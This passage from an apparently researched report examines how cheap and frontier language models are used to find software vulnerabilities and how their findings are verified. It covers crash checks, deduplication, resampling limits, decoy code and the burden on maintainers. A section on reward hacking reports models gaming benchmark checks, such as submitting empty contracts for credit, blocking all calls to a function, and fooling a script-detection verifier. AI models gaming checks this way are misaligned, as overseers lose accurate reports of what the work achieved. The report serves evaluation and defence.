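A program can also stop because it has run out of memory or failed one of its own internal checks. In Ding and Wu's test, 1,435 of GLM-5.3's final inputs crashed the vulnerable program, and 15 of these (1.0%) produced no valid sanitizer report, mostly for these two reasons. Ten of the 15 still passed the before-and-after test, because scoring was based only on how the program exited. Timeouts also counted as "no crash", so an input that made the fixed version hang could pass.

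Ignoring every out-of-memory failure would miss some real bugs. One CyberGym program, for example, did not reject negative lengths. On a 32-bit build, a negative length became a request for two gigabytes of memory, and the recorded failure was an out-of-memory error. GLM-5.3's input triggered the same fault, but the sanitizer reported a negative size.

### What a real crash leaves open

An attacker may be unable to trigger even a genuine fault in the program. A fuzz driver often calls an internal function directly, whereas the finished product may first pass the data through other code that rejects the dangerous input. The sanitizer report covers only the path the driver took, so someone has to trace the path from the product's external inputs to the faulty line to determine whether an attacker could reach it.

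A crash also doesn't show that a bug is new. In benchmark runs on old software, Wang and colleagues collected 759 crashes on versions that already contained the fix for the target bug. Only 35 of the inputs that caused these crashes still crashed the latest versions. After removing duplicates and analysing the causes by hand, the researchers identified nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. They also found 18 cases where the original fix was incomplete.

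Crashes vary in severity, too. Following a null pointer usually just stops the program, while writing outside a buffer may let an attacker take control of it. CyberGym covers 28 types of crash and gives each the same credit. Other benchmarks test whether a model can turn a crash into a working exploit.

Finally, the crash may come from a different bug than the one in the report. Of GLM-5.3's 1,507 final answers, 1,286 passed CyberGym's before-and-after test. Ding and Wu compared each crash with the reference crash for its task. Where the error type and the top of the call stack did not clearly match, another language model read the code and judged whether the cause was the same. Of the passing inputs, 89 (6.9%) had triggered a different bug, and 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Excluding both groups lowered the success rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Nobody independently checked the verdicts,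 so their error rate is unknown.

One of the 89 involved HarfBuzz, a library that lays out text. The target was an overflow in the code for one kind of font table, but GLM-5.3's input triggered an unchecked index in the parser for another font format. The input passed because the developers had fixed both bugs between the two versions.

The test can also reject an input that triggers the right bug. Another 149 final inputs failed because they crashed both versions, but the procedure classified 20 of them as having triggered the right bug in the vulnerable version. An incomplete fix can cause this. In rawspeed, a library for decoding photographs, the developers had added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the code for green ones. GLM-5.3's input triggered the right bug but also crashed the fixed version, apparently through the code for green pixels. Ding and Wu's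 audit identified 178 tasks (11.8%) in which the fix had left open a path that still matched the task's description.

These mistakes distort claims that a model reproduced a particular vulnerability. They matter less if the goal is to find any exploitable flaw, because the second HarfBuzz bug would then be as useful as the first.

### Passing the check without finding a bug

A model rewarded for passing a check may find a way to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The helper function that inflated some of the Naptime scores was an accidental loophole of this kind.

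Other security benchmarks have had similar problems. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests models on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. An early version gave partial credit for any attack that compiled, and models earned it by submitting empty contracts. When asked to repair a contract, some models blocked the attack by making the function reject every call, including legitimate ones. *RECEIPT* (2026) concerns cross-site scripting, a web flaw that lets an attacker's script run in a victim's browser. If a simple verifier watched for the script, a model could fool it by running the script through its own browser automation.

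A crash check is harder to cheat if the tester takes only the input file from the model and runs it on a clean copy of the program. Ding and Wu did this after each run ended, and GLM-5.3 never had access to the fixed version. Using a clean copy stops a model from tampering with the program, but its input can still trigger the wrong bug.

The check is weaker for new bugs, where a model may write the patch as well as the input. A bad patch can stop a crash without fixing its cause. Meta measured this in 2025 with AutoPatchBench, a set of bugs that fuzzers had found. Each model produced patches that compiled and stopped the original crash for about 60% of the 113 simpler bugs. Only 5% to 11% also passed ten minutes of further fuzzing and a comparison with the behaviour of the developers' fix. Security experts examined 44 patches that had passed the fuzzing and accepted five.

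Developers also use such checks as rewards in training, which can teach models to exploit the loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight model from Xiaomi, describes how the developers used agents to look for loopholes in the training tasks and fixed the ones they found. They detected reward hacking in fewer than 2% of attempts during the final training run. Only 4% of the training tasks concerned cybersecurity, so the rate for security tasks alone could be quite different.

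Even a low rate of false passes matters when a model is run many times. Suppose 2% of runs end in a false pass, whichever model is used. A strong model that finds the bug in 10% of its runs needs about ten runs per real success, and those runs produce 0.2 false passes on average. A cheap model that finds the bug in 1% of its runs needs about 100 runs, which produce two false passes on average. The user then has to tell the one real result from the two false ones, and that work can cost more than the runs.

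### Counting distinct bugs

Many different inputs can trigger the same fault, so the number of crashes overstates the number of bugs. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects. It produced 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities by hand. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed vulnerabilities.

Automatic tools usually group crashes by call stack. A tool computes a short code, called a stack hash, from the few functions nearest the crash, often three to five, and treats two crashes as the same bug if their hashes match.

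Grouping crashes by their stack traces can overcount or undercount bugs. If two parts of a program call the same faulty function, a tool that looks far enough up the stack will count one bug as two. If two faulty functions damage data that a third function later uses, both crashes may happen in that third function, and the tool will count two bugs as one. The more of the stack a tool compares, the more likely it is to overcount and the less likely it is to undercount.

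Klees and colleagues measured the errors on cxxfilt, a small tool that makes encoded C++ names readable. They counted two crashing inputs as one bug if the same fix stopped both crashes, which gave a total of nine bugs. Stack hashes from the three functions nearest the crash gave a count of 595, which is 66 times too high. The fuzzer AFL compares the paths that inputs take through the code, and its count was 57,044. Stack hashes also merged some bugs, since about 16% of the hashes appeared with more than one bug. These figures come from a single program, and Klees and colleagues left open whether others would give similar results.

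Among GLM-5.3's passing inputs, 494 caused crashes that did not clearly match the reference crash by error type and top three functions. The review judged that 405 of these (82%) still had the same cause as the reference crash. *GPTrace* (2025), which uses a language model to group crashes, also found that small differences in the stack led an older tool to split one bug into several. Another method, DeFault, usually produced fewer groups than there were bugs. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) also points out that stack overflows corrupt the stack record used for comparison.

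Grouping crashes by the patch that fixes them follows their cause more closely. The repair system in *PatchIsland* (2026) automates this by rerunning the waiting crashes after it produces each patch and grouping those that the patch removes. The method assumes that each patch completely repairs exactly one fault, a condition that *FuzzerAid* (2022) states as a requirement that patches be "minimal". A patch that repairs two faults puts two bugs in one group, and an incomplete patch splits one bug across groups. Klees and colleagues had to divide one large code change into five separate fixes before they could use it.

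Grouping errors matter more as the number of runs grows. If a model finds an easy bug in half of its runs and a hard one in 1% of them, 100 runs produce about 50 crashes from the easy bug and one from the hard bug. If a tool wrongly groups that one crash with the others, it discards the hard bug, which is the kind the extra runs were meant to find. Stack hashing could have done this on cxxfilt, where one of the nine bugs was triggered by only two inputs, and other bugs produced the same hashes as those inputs.

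## Findings that no crash can confirm

Many serious flaws never trigger a sanitizer, even when a model has reported them correctly. For these flaws, someone who runs a cheap model many times needs another way to separate real findings from false ones.

### Flaws that leave no crash

Suppose an online shop shows each invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number. Security researchers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a kind of missing authorization check. The server runs its code correctly and returns a valid page. The page is a leak only because customers should not see each other's invoices, and that rule may not appear anywhere in the code.

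Authentication bypasses, like the two in Hacktron's benchmark, don't crash the program either. In an injection flaw, a program passes a visitor's text to a database, which runs part of it as a command. Cryptographic flaws can be even harder to notice, because a program that picks predictable keys still produces output that looks properly encrypted.

Security Boulevard's *Are There IDORs Lurking in Your Code?* (2026) reports that broken access control accounts for roughly half of the high- and critical-severity findings in recent data from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounties often cover websites, so the share in other kinds of software may be lower.

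### Tests, model reviewers and people

The closest substitute for a crash is a test written for the particular flaw. To test whether one user can read another's invoices, a tester creates two accounts, logs in to one, requests an invoice that belongs to the other and checks whether the server returns it. This requires a working copy of the application with realistic users and data. The tester also has to know the correct behaviour, because the test would give the same result on a site that publishes its invoices on purpose.

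A second model can review the report instead, which costs less but gives weaker evidence that the bug is real. A model can also screen its own findings, as in Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison of 24 configurations, though it may repeat the misreading that led to a false one. A person who knows the application can judge what its developers intended, but this kind of review is slow and expensive.

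*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system from the security vendor Knostic that combines model review with tests. The system first discards functions that outside input cannot reach, then a model discards those it considers unexploitable. In the cryptography library OpenSSL, these two steps reduced 15,232 functions to 49. A model looks for flaws in the remaining code, then plays a remote attacker who has only a browser and no administrator rights. The model must try several attacks and show harm to someone other than the attacker. For each finding that survives, a model writes a test and runs it in an isolated container.

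If the test breaks, the model can correct it up to three times. A test that runs but does not reproduce the flaw is ambiguous, because either the finding or the test may be wrong. Versions of Anthropic's Claude do all the model work in OpenAnt, so one misunderstanding could pass through every stage. Korda and Evron also limit the system to flaws in which outside input reaches a dangerous operation, and exclude many flaws that come from missing functions or violated specifications.

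### Repetition with an imperfect verifier

The table assumes a codebase of 1,000 units, such as functions, of which five contain a real bug. In each run, a model flags a unit with a real bug 30% of the time and a harmless unit 5% of the time. The user collects every unit that at least one run flags. The last two columns show what remains if a reviewer accepts 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones.

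| Independent runs | Real bugs found | False findings | Real bugs after review | False findings after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 50 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 225 | 3.7 | 23 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 399 | 4.4 | 40 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 638 | 4.5 | 64 |

After ten runs, a perfect check would leave only the 4.9 real bugs. Without a check, the user also has about 400 false findings to go through, and only 1.2% of the list is real, down from 2.9% after one run. The tenth run adds about 0.06 real bugs and 31 false findings, because the earlier runs have found most of the bugs but flagged only about a third of the harmless units.

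The reviewer in the table removes 90% of false findings, but after ten runs the false findings that remain still outnumber real ones by about nine to one. A reviewer who kept every real bug would have to reject about 98.8% of false findings for half of the final list to be real.

Another option is to keep only units that several runs flag. Requiring three flags out of ten leaves a much better list, with about 3.1 real bugs and 11 false findings. These figures hold only if false alarms fall on different units each time. If the same 50 harmless units look suspicious in every run, ten runs produce only 50 false findings, but voting removes none of them. Voting also discards bugs that the model rarely finds, which are the ones extra runs are meant to add.

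Real scanners differ in how consistent they are. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, an audit of the company's own benchmark, frontier models found only 15% of the vulnerabilities but reported nearly the same ones in every scan, so repeating the scan adds little. Another group of systems found more, but the additional vulnerabilities appeared in only one or two of five runs. Repeated runs would collect more of these, while a strict vote across runs would discard them.

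### The limit on resampling a weak model

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that no number of attempts can overcome an imperfect verifier. When a user samples answers from a model until the verifier accepts one, allowing more attempts raises the chance that the verifier accepts something but does not change the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

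For a single task, suppose that an attempt is correct with probability p, and that the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is:

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, repeated sampling can raise accuracy to at most 95% for a model that is right half the time, 69% for one that is right 10% of the time and 17% for one that is right 1% of the time. A strong model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt therefore beats the 10% model, however many attempts the weaker model gets.

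*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the success rate after a fixed number of attempts, which is the limit multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. The 10% model reaches 55% after ten attempts and 66% after twenty. Compared with a verifier that accepts no wrong answers, the loss is at most the number of attempts times f, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. If f is 0.1%, ten attempts lose at most one percentage point. A well-run crash check can come close to that rate, which is why repetition suits memory errors better than authorization flaws.

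Stroebl and colleagues tested their argument on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier, then a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even when attempts cost nothing. Models solve the easy tasks early, and on the hard tasks that remain, a wrong program is more likely to pass before a correct one does. For some model families, the harm from wrong programs grew slowly with more attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile at low penalties.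 Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the families differed.

Iyengar's measurements on HumanEval seem to point the other way. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. At the same acceptance rates, about 3% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's mistakes are rarer but harder to catch. If bug reports behave the same way, a reviewer tuned on a weak model's false reports may let through too many from a strong one.

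These experiments used 2024 models on programming exercises, in which the user needs one correct answer. Someone searching for bugs can keep several findings, so a false finding takes time to check but does not displace a real one. They can keep sampling as long as the checking is worth the time.

### Combining several weak verifiers

If the verifier limits what repeated sampling can achieve, a better verifier raises that limit. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a stronger verifier, Weaver, by combining 33 weak ones. Some were models prompted to judge answers, and others were reward models, which are trained to score them. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy and weights it accordingly, because a simple average would give poor verifiers as much influence as good ones.

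Weaver uses a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions to estimate the share of answers that are correct. If verifiers make their errors independently, how often two of them agree depends only on that share and on their accuracies. Weaver then finds the accuracies that best fit the agreement rates of all the pairs and uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, and choosing the most common answer raised this to 72.2%. Weaver, which combines the scores of many verifiers to choose an answer, reached 87.7%. This was slightly above the 86.7% that OpenAI's stronger o3-mini scored with a single attempt, while a perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. Running so many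 verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a small model trained to imitate their combined score kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

This result weakens Stroebl and colleagues' practical conclusion that a cheap model cannot catch up, at least where many verifiers are available and their errors differ. It is still consistent with their formula, since Weaver mainly works by lowering f.

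Judge models' errors are often too similar for extra votes to help much. Iyengar examined published verdicts from eight judge models on mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Using nine votes instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers by a factor of 1.052 and that of correct answers by only 1.026, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, nine votes added 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from. Extra votes lower the limit on the success rate when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

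Weaver's score also worked less well in Iyengar's GPQA data. Choosing the top-scoring answer succeeded about 43% of the time, less often than relying on a single judge's vote. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1%, but on a subset of GPQA and with a newer Llama model, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

None of these tests involved security. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Weaver struggled on a mathematics set where few of the sampled answers were correct, and bug search can have the same problem. In the ten-run example above, only 1.2% of the findings are real, so a labelled sample of 1% of them, or four findings, would have only about a 5% chance of including a real bug.

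### Code that wastes checking effort

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that makes verification itself harder by adding harmless code that looks vulnerable. They built each decoy from the pattern of a real CVE and placed its dangerous operation behind a condition that no input can meet. One condition requires a number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by a very large number N. The defender can prove that no such number exists because they know the prime factors of N, but nobody knows a practical way to prove it without those factors.

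The researchers added five decoys to each of 70 code versions from 33 open-source projects, then gave the original and altered versions to five open-weight models (Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3). Every run used the same harness and had a three-hour limit. A sanitizer crash had to confirm each finding, and they counted distinct crashes.

The models spent between 30.6% and 51.5% of their output investigating decoys. Models that spent more of their output on decoys lost more of their real findings, from 38.7% for GLM-5.3 to 60.4% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Additional experiments with Qwen3.8-Flash suggest that it lost findings because the decoys raised suspicions that were hard to resolve, not because they gave it more to read. Plainly harmless insertions took up more of its output than some partial decoys did, but reduced its findings the least.

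Warning Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys reduced the effort it spent on them, but it still found 37.2% fewer bugs in the code with decoys than in the original code with the same warning. The warning also reduced its findings in the original code, which had no decoys.

Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of the cost. All five models lost findings across a varied set of projects, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall effect. The exact percentages and the order of the models are less certain, since two runs of the same model can differ considerably. They also did not test whether many repeated runs would recover the lost bugs.

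Every finding needed a crash, so a decoy could waste a model's time but could not become a false finding. In a search for flaws that cause no crash, a model that failed to work out whether a decoy was a real flaw could report it anyway, and a reviewer would have to answer the same question. Decoys might therefore do more damage in such a search, although nobody has measured this in the study's setting.

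### Semgrep's test on access-control flaws

The best-known result for a cheap model on flaws that don't cause a crash comes from *We have Mythos at Home*, in which the scanning vendor Semgrep tested models on finding IDORs. The open-weight GLM-5.2, with a short prompt and a simple harness, beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Semgrep ranked the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are real) and recall. According to Tabbit's summary, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, Claude Code 32%, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex 20%. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4, scored 17%, so GLM-5.2's result does not extend to open-weight models in general. Semgrep's own harness, which first lists the places where an application accepts requests and directs the model to them, scored higher than GLM-5.2, and the harness made a larger difference than the choice of model.

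An F1 of 39% can describe very different scanners. One could find 25% of the flaws with 90% of its reports correct, and another could find 90% of the flaws with 25% of its reports correct. Repeated runs would help the first scanner but overwhelm the second one's user with false findings. The summary also gives a cost of about $0.17 per real flaw for GLM-5.2, which is too low to include paying a person to reject the false findings.

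The test covered one kind of flaw in one limited dataset and ran each model once, so it does not directly measure the effect of repetition. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited it and a test by the company Graphistry as evidence that GLM-5.2 performed as well as leading US models, which is a broader claim than one run on IDORs can support. In August 2026, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* used the same benchmark and concluded that GLM-5.3 and new Grok models were catching up with frontier models but "aren't there yet".

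In an earlier Semgrep study of the same kind of flaw, Claude Code and Codex reported 15 real vulnerabilities and 93 false ones, according to Plushcap's summary, so about 14% of the reports were correct. The models did best when the authorization logic was missing or was in a single function or file. They did poorly when it was spread across several files, and their output changed from run to run.

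### The burden on maintainers

A company that scans its own code also has to check the results. When outsiders send unchecked findings to an open-source project, the work of checking them falls on its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

The most prominent case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained in early 2024 that AI-generated reports were disrupting the project's security work. By mid-2025, the project classed about 20% of its bug bounty reports as low-quality AI output, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of the bounty, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

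On these figures, the maintainers handled about 19 invalid reports for every valid one. AI seems to have been only part of the problem, since about three quarters of the reports were invalid but not classed as AI output, although some of those may also have been written by AI.

Ding and colleagues argue that maintainers can no longer treat a clear, well-organised report as a sign that its author studied the problem, because a language model can write one about a flaw that does not exist. Maintainers have to reconstruct the report's argument and look for the mistake, which takes longer than dismissing an obviously bad report.

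Bugs that have already been fixed can cause similar trouble. Developers often fix a security flaw without announcing it or requesting a CVE number. A model that has seen the fix in its training data could present the flaw as a new discovery, and a maintainer would find no public record showing otherwise. If the flaw caused a crash, the maintainer could quickly run the crash input on the current version and see that it no longer crashes. An authorization flaw has no crash input, so the maintainer may have to write a test to check whether the flaw is still there.

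## Cheap models run repeatedly on code known to be vulnerable

Several groups have run cheap models repeatedly on code with known flaws and counted how often the models found the flaws. These tests mostly measure whether a model recognises a bug in the code it is reading, because the tester has already narrowed down where to look. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell bug-finding systems.

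### How much four runs add to one

For HoF-Bench, Simecek and colleagues tested ten cheap models on 95 CVEs that AISLE's own AI system had discovered in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Five were open-weight and five were small proprietary models. The ten models cost between $0.03 and $1.50 per million input tokens.

In each task, the model received the vulnerable version of a project and the names of one to seven files to examine, always including the faulty one. The named files had a median total of 911 lines per task. The model could report up to five findings per run. Three rounds of model review followed, and a final model call decided which findings to keep. A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, then compared the remaining findings with the CVE, without being told which model had written them. A finding counted only if it identified the same faulty code, cause, conditions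 for an attack and impact as the CVE.

Every model examined each CVE four times with a generated briefing about the code and four times without one. Each model found about 12 to 20 more CVEs in four runs than in one. The best model, the proprietary GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs in four runs. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62 with the briefing and 56 without it, while Mistral Small 4 found the fewest, 38 with it and 36 without. Overall, the briefing made only a small difference, which chance could explain.

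In 62% of the cases where a model found a CVE at all, it missed that CVE in at least one of its four runs. A single run is therefore a poor measure of what these models can find.

The choice of CVEs probably raised the scores, because an AI system had already found every one of them. The CVEs are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. All the authors worked for or with AISLE. Nobody has checked the judge model's decisions by hand, although the company released the data for others to audit. None of the ten models tested on HoF-Bench was a frontier model, so the results don't show how many runs of a cheap model match one run of a frontier model.

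*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Snyk, 2026), from another security vendor, found much less variation between runs. Snyk ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with the output of its own scanner. Of the 158 model findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared in only one. Extra runs therefore mostly added unmatched findings.

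Some of the unmatched reports may be correct, since the scanner can miss bugs. In one application, all 25 model runs reported a database injection in a function that only printed the query and never ran it. In another, all 25 reported an injection that Snyk now thinks is probably real. Agreement between runs did not distinguish the false report from the probably true one.

The applications were much smaller than the projects in HoF-Bench, and a finding counted as a match if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong place. Both choices make it easier for a model to succeed on every run, so repeated runs add less.

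### Results by programming language

In HoF-Bench, the models' success depended heavily on the programming language of the code. With the briefing, the median model found 81% of the JavaScript CVEs in four runs, 63% of the PHP ones (PHP is a language used mainly for websites) and 31% of the C ones. Of the 11 CVEs that none of the ten models found, nine were in C. Of the 21 that all ten found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP.

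Differences in the types of flaw found in each language do not fully explain the gap. Among authentication and authorization flaws, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript CVE, but only 3.0 found each C CVE. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the files of a web application usually show where untrusted input enters, whereas a flaw in C may depend on values that many functions in other files have changed. Tasks with more code were also harder.

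This weakens the case for pairing cheap models with crash checks, because sanitizers work mainly on languages like C, where these models found the fewest bugs, and few flaws in web applications cause a crash. However, the C set also includes bugs that aren't memory errors, such as faults in how curl checks certificates, some of which no model found. The 31% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the models find bugs that cause crashes.

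### Open-weight and frontier models with equal repeats

In a university study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models, some open-weight and some frontier, on the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. Every model ran three times on each plugin with each of five prompts, two of which named the type of flaw to look for. Two of the researchers read the reports and checked whether each described the known flaw.

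Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 63% of its runs and the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 in 48%, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Two smaller open-weight Qwen models found it in 35% and 37% of their runs.

The published figures suggest that three MiniMax runs did about as well as one Claude run. MiniMax succeeded in 29 of its 60 runs, and its results varied across the three repeats in 5 of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. It must therefore have found the flaw at least once in 12 or 13 of the combinations. Claude found it in an average of 12.7 combinations per run.

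Claude also gained from repetition. By the same calculation, at least one of three runs found the flaw in 15 of the 20 combinations. The other five all involved the plugin Responsive Lightbox, and none of the six models found its flaw in 90 runs. The plugin first makes the user's text safe and then alters it, which undoes the protection. Models that examined this code concluded from the first step that an attack was impossible. The flaw also requires a setting that is off by default, and the models may have treated it as off.

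The study tested only four plugins, so it gives only a rough idea of how many MiniMax runs replace one Claude run. It also leaves out the work of checking the reports, which contained more than 1,600 findings in total, because the researchers looked only for the four known flaws.

### The price of reaching 90%

Hacktron's test on the login service oauth2-proxy also reports the price of each scan. One of its researchers had found the two authentication flaws by guiding Anthropic's Claude Code, which took about $200 in tokens and one to two days of work. Hacktron then tried eight models in its own pipeline, which had already mapped the code and marked its entry points and data flows. All eight were proprietary, so the test compares small models with large ones but doesn't show how open-weight models compare with closed ones.

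The last two columns of the table are calculated from Hacktron's results. They show the cost of running enough scans to have at least a 90% chance of finding each flaw, assuming the true success rate is the same as in the test.

| Model | Flaw A | Flaw B | Findings per scan | Cost per scan | Cost for 90% on A | Cost for 90% on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 | $79 | $79 | $158 |
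| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1,120 | $122 | $244 | $732 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 180 | $7.30 | unknown | $51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 | $12 | $24 | $60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 490 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 78 | $2.80 | $62 | $20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 390 | $55 | $110 | $110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 | $3.70 | $3.70 | $3.70 |

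According to Hacktron, 20 scans with GPT-5.4 nano bring the chance of finding flaw A to almost 90%, and two scans with GPT-5.4 mini bring it to 90%. The arithmetic is right, as the calculated chances are 88% and 91%. Nano needs 22 scans to pass 90%, which cost $62. That is less than one scan with Claude Opus but more than two scans with the larger GPT-5.4, which cost $24. For flaw B, however, nano costs a third as much as GPT-5.4. A user looking for unknown flaws therefore cannot tell in advance which model will be cheaper.

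These costs are based on very few scans. One success in ten scans is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. A 90% chance of finding flaw A could therefore take anywhere from 4 to about 900 nano scans. For mini, the range is 1 to 6.

The table also leaves out the cost of checking the findings. Twenty-two nano scans would return up to 1,700 candidates, some of them duplicates, compared with about 260 from one Opus scan. The price of a scan also depends partly on the number of findings, because each one triggers further model calls. This is why GPT-5.4 cost only slightly more per scan than GPT-5.4 mini, which produced 16 times as many findings.

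Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did far better than the other small models. Hacktron had often used Flash models during development and suspects its prompts may suit them, so another scanner might not get the same result.

### Ten small-model runs on Pillow

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) compares ten runs of a small model with single runs of stronger ones. The IBM Research system turns fixes for past CVEs into rules about risky uses of particular functions. Ordinary software lists every place in a program that matches a rule and discards those that are clearly safe. A model then judges the remaining places in small batches, reading the surrounding code where needed.

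The test used an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, and every run judged the same 8,115 places in the code. GPT-5 mini flagged between 125 and 147 places per run. Its ten runs flagged 243 different places in total, 56 of them in every run and 55 in only one. On average, five runs combined flagged 86% of the 243.

Wu and colleagues then ran six other models once each. The ten GPT-5 mini runs together had flagged 97% to 99% of the places that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 luna flagged. The GPT-5.5 run cost about $900 and flagged 127 places. GPT-5 mini runs cost $161 on average, so a user could make five for roughly the same price and expect them to flag about 208.

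The repeated runs stopped before the system's dynamic check, which tries to trigger each suspected bug in a running program, so more flagged places do not necessarily mean more bugs. Wu and colleagues ran this check on 2,125 findings from 14 other projects. Only 644 (30%) produced evidence such as a crash, and 1,099 turned out not to be bugs or not to be exploitable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only eight places in Pillow for $330, but without the check, it is unclear whether it missed most of the real bugs or rejected most of the false ones.

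The results were less impressive on real vulnerabilities. Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were already in the old version. Only five of these were among the 8,115 places. GPT-5 mini found four of the five at least once in ten runs, while a typical run found one. The system missed the other 16 before any model judged them, mostly because no rule had picked out the faulty place. More runs or a better model at the judging stage would not have found them.

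When GPT-5 mini's verdict on one place changed between runs, its verdicts on others in the same batch tended to change too. It switched between "buggy" and "safe" on 509 places, and these came from only 153 of the 1,345 batches. Ten judgments in one batch therefore give less varied results than ten separate ones, which a simple count of attempts doesn't show.

### Why mixing models helps

Repeated runs of one model share its weaknesses. Suppose half the bugs in a program involve memory and half involve login rules. Model A finds 80% of the memory bugs per run but only 10% of the login bugs, and model B does the reverse, so each finds 45% of all the bugs in a single run. Two runs of model A find 96% of the memory bugs but only 19% of the login bugs, or 57.5% overall. One run of each model finds 82% of each kind.

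More generally, suppose one run of model A misses a bug with probability a and one run of model B misses it with probability b. Two runs of A both miss it with probability a², two runs of B with probability b², and one run of each with probability ab. The average of a² and b² exceeds ab by:

(a − b)² / 2

If two models' success rates differ, running each model once therefore misses fewer bugs than the average of running one model twice and running the other twice. Running the better model twice may still miss fewer bugs than running each once if the other model is worse at everything.

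Running several models can find more bugs than rerunning one, even when a simple rule predicts the same success rate for all of them. Under the Beta-Binomial model with the κ of 6.8 from *Silent Failures*, 20 runs of one model would find a bug with a predicted success rate of 10% about 63% of the time, because repetition does not change how good the model is at that bug. Twenty different models with one run each would find it 88% of the time if their strengths and weaknesses were independent. Real models probably share many weaknesses, so the actual gain should be smaller.

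On HoF-Bench, one run from each of the four leading models together found an average of 68 CVEs, while four runs of GPT-5.6 luna, the best model, found 65. The gain is small, and Simecek and colleagues picked the four models after seeing their scores. Still, the mix found more even though three of its four runs came from weaker models.

The gain was larger for a given budget. Twelve runs split across three inexpensive models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. Because the three-model set also had three times as many runs, the comparison does not separate the effect of more models from the effect of more runs. Both totals include the repeated model reviews, which made up most of the cost. GPT-5.6 luna is itself a small model, the best of the cheap ones, so the comparison does not show a saving over a frontier model.

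*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper from AISLE, reported a much larger saving. The researchers ran 50 models ten times each on 50 public CVEs. The strongest model could be expected to find 26.7 of the 50 in a single run. Reaching at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more cost $41 with repeated runs of the strongest model and under $1 with a mix of cheap models.

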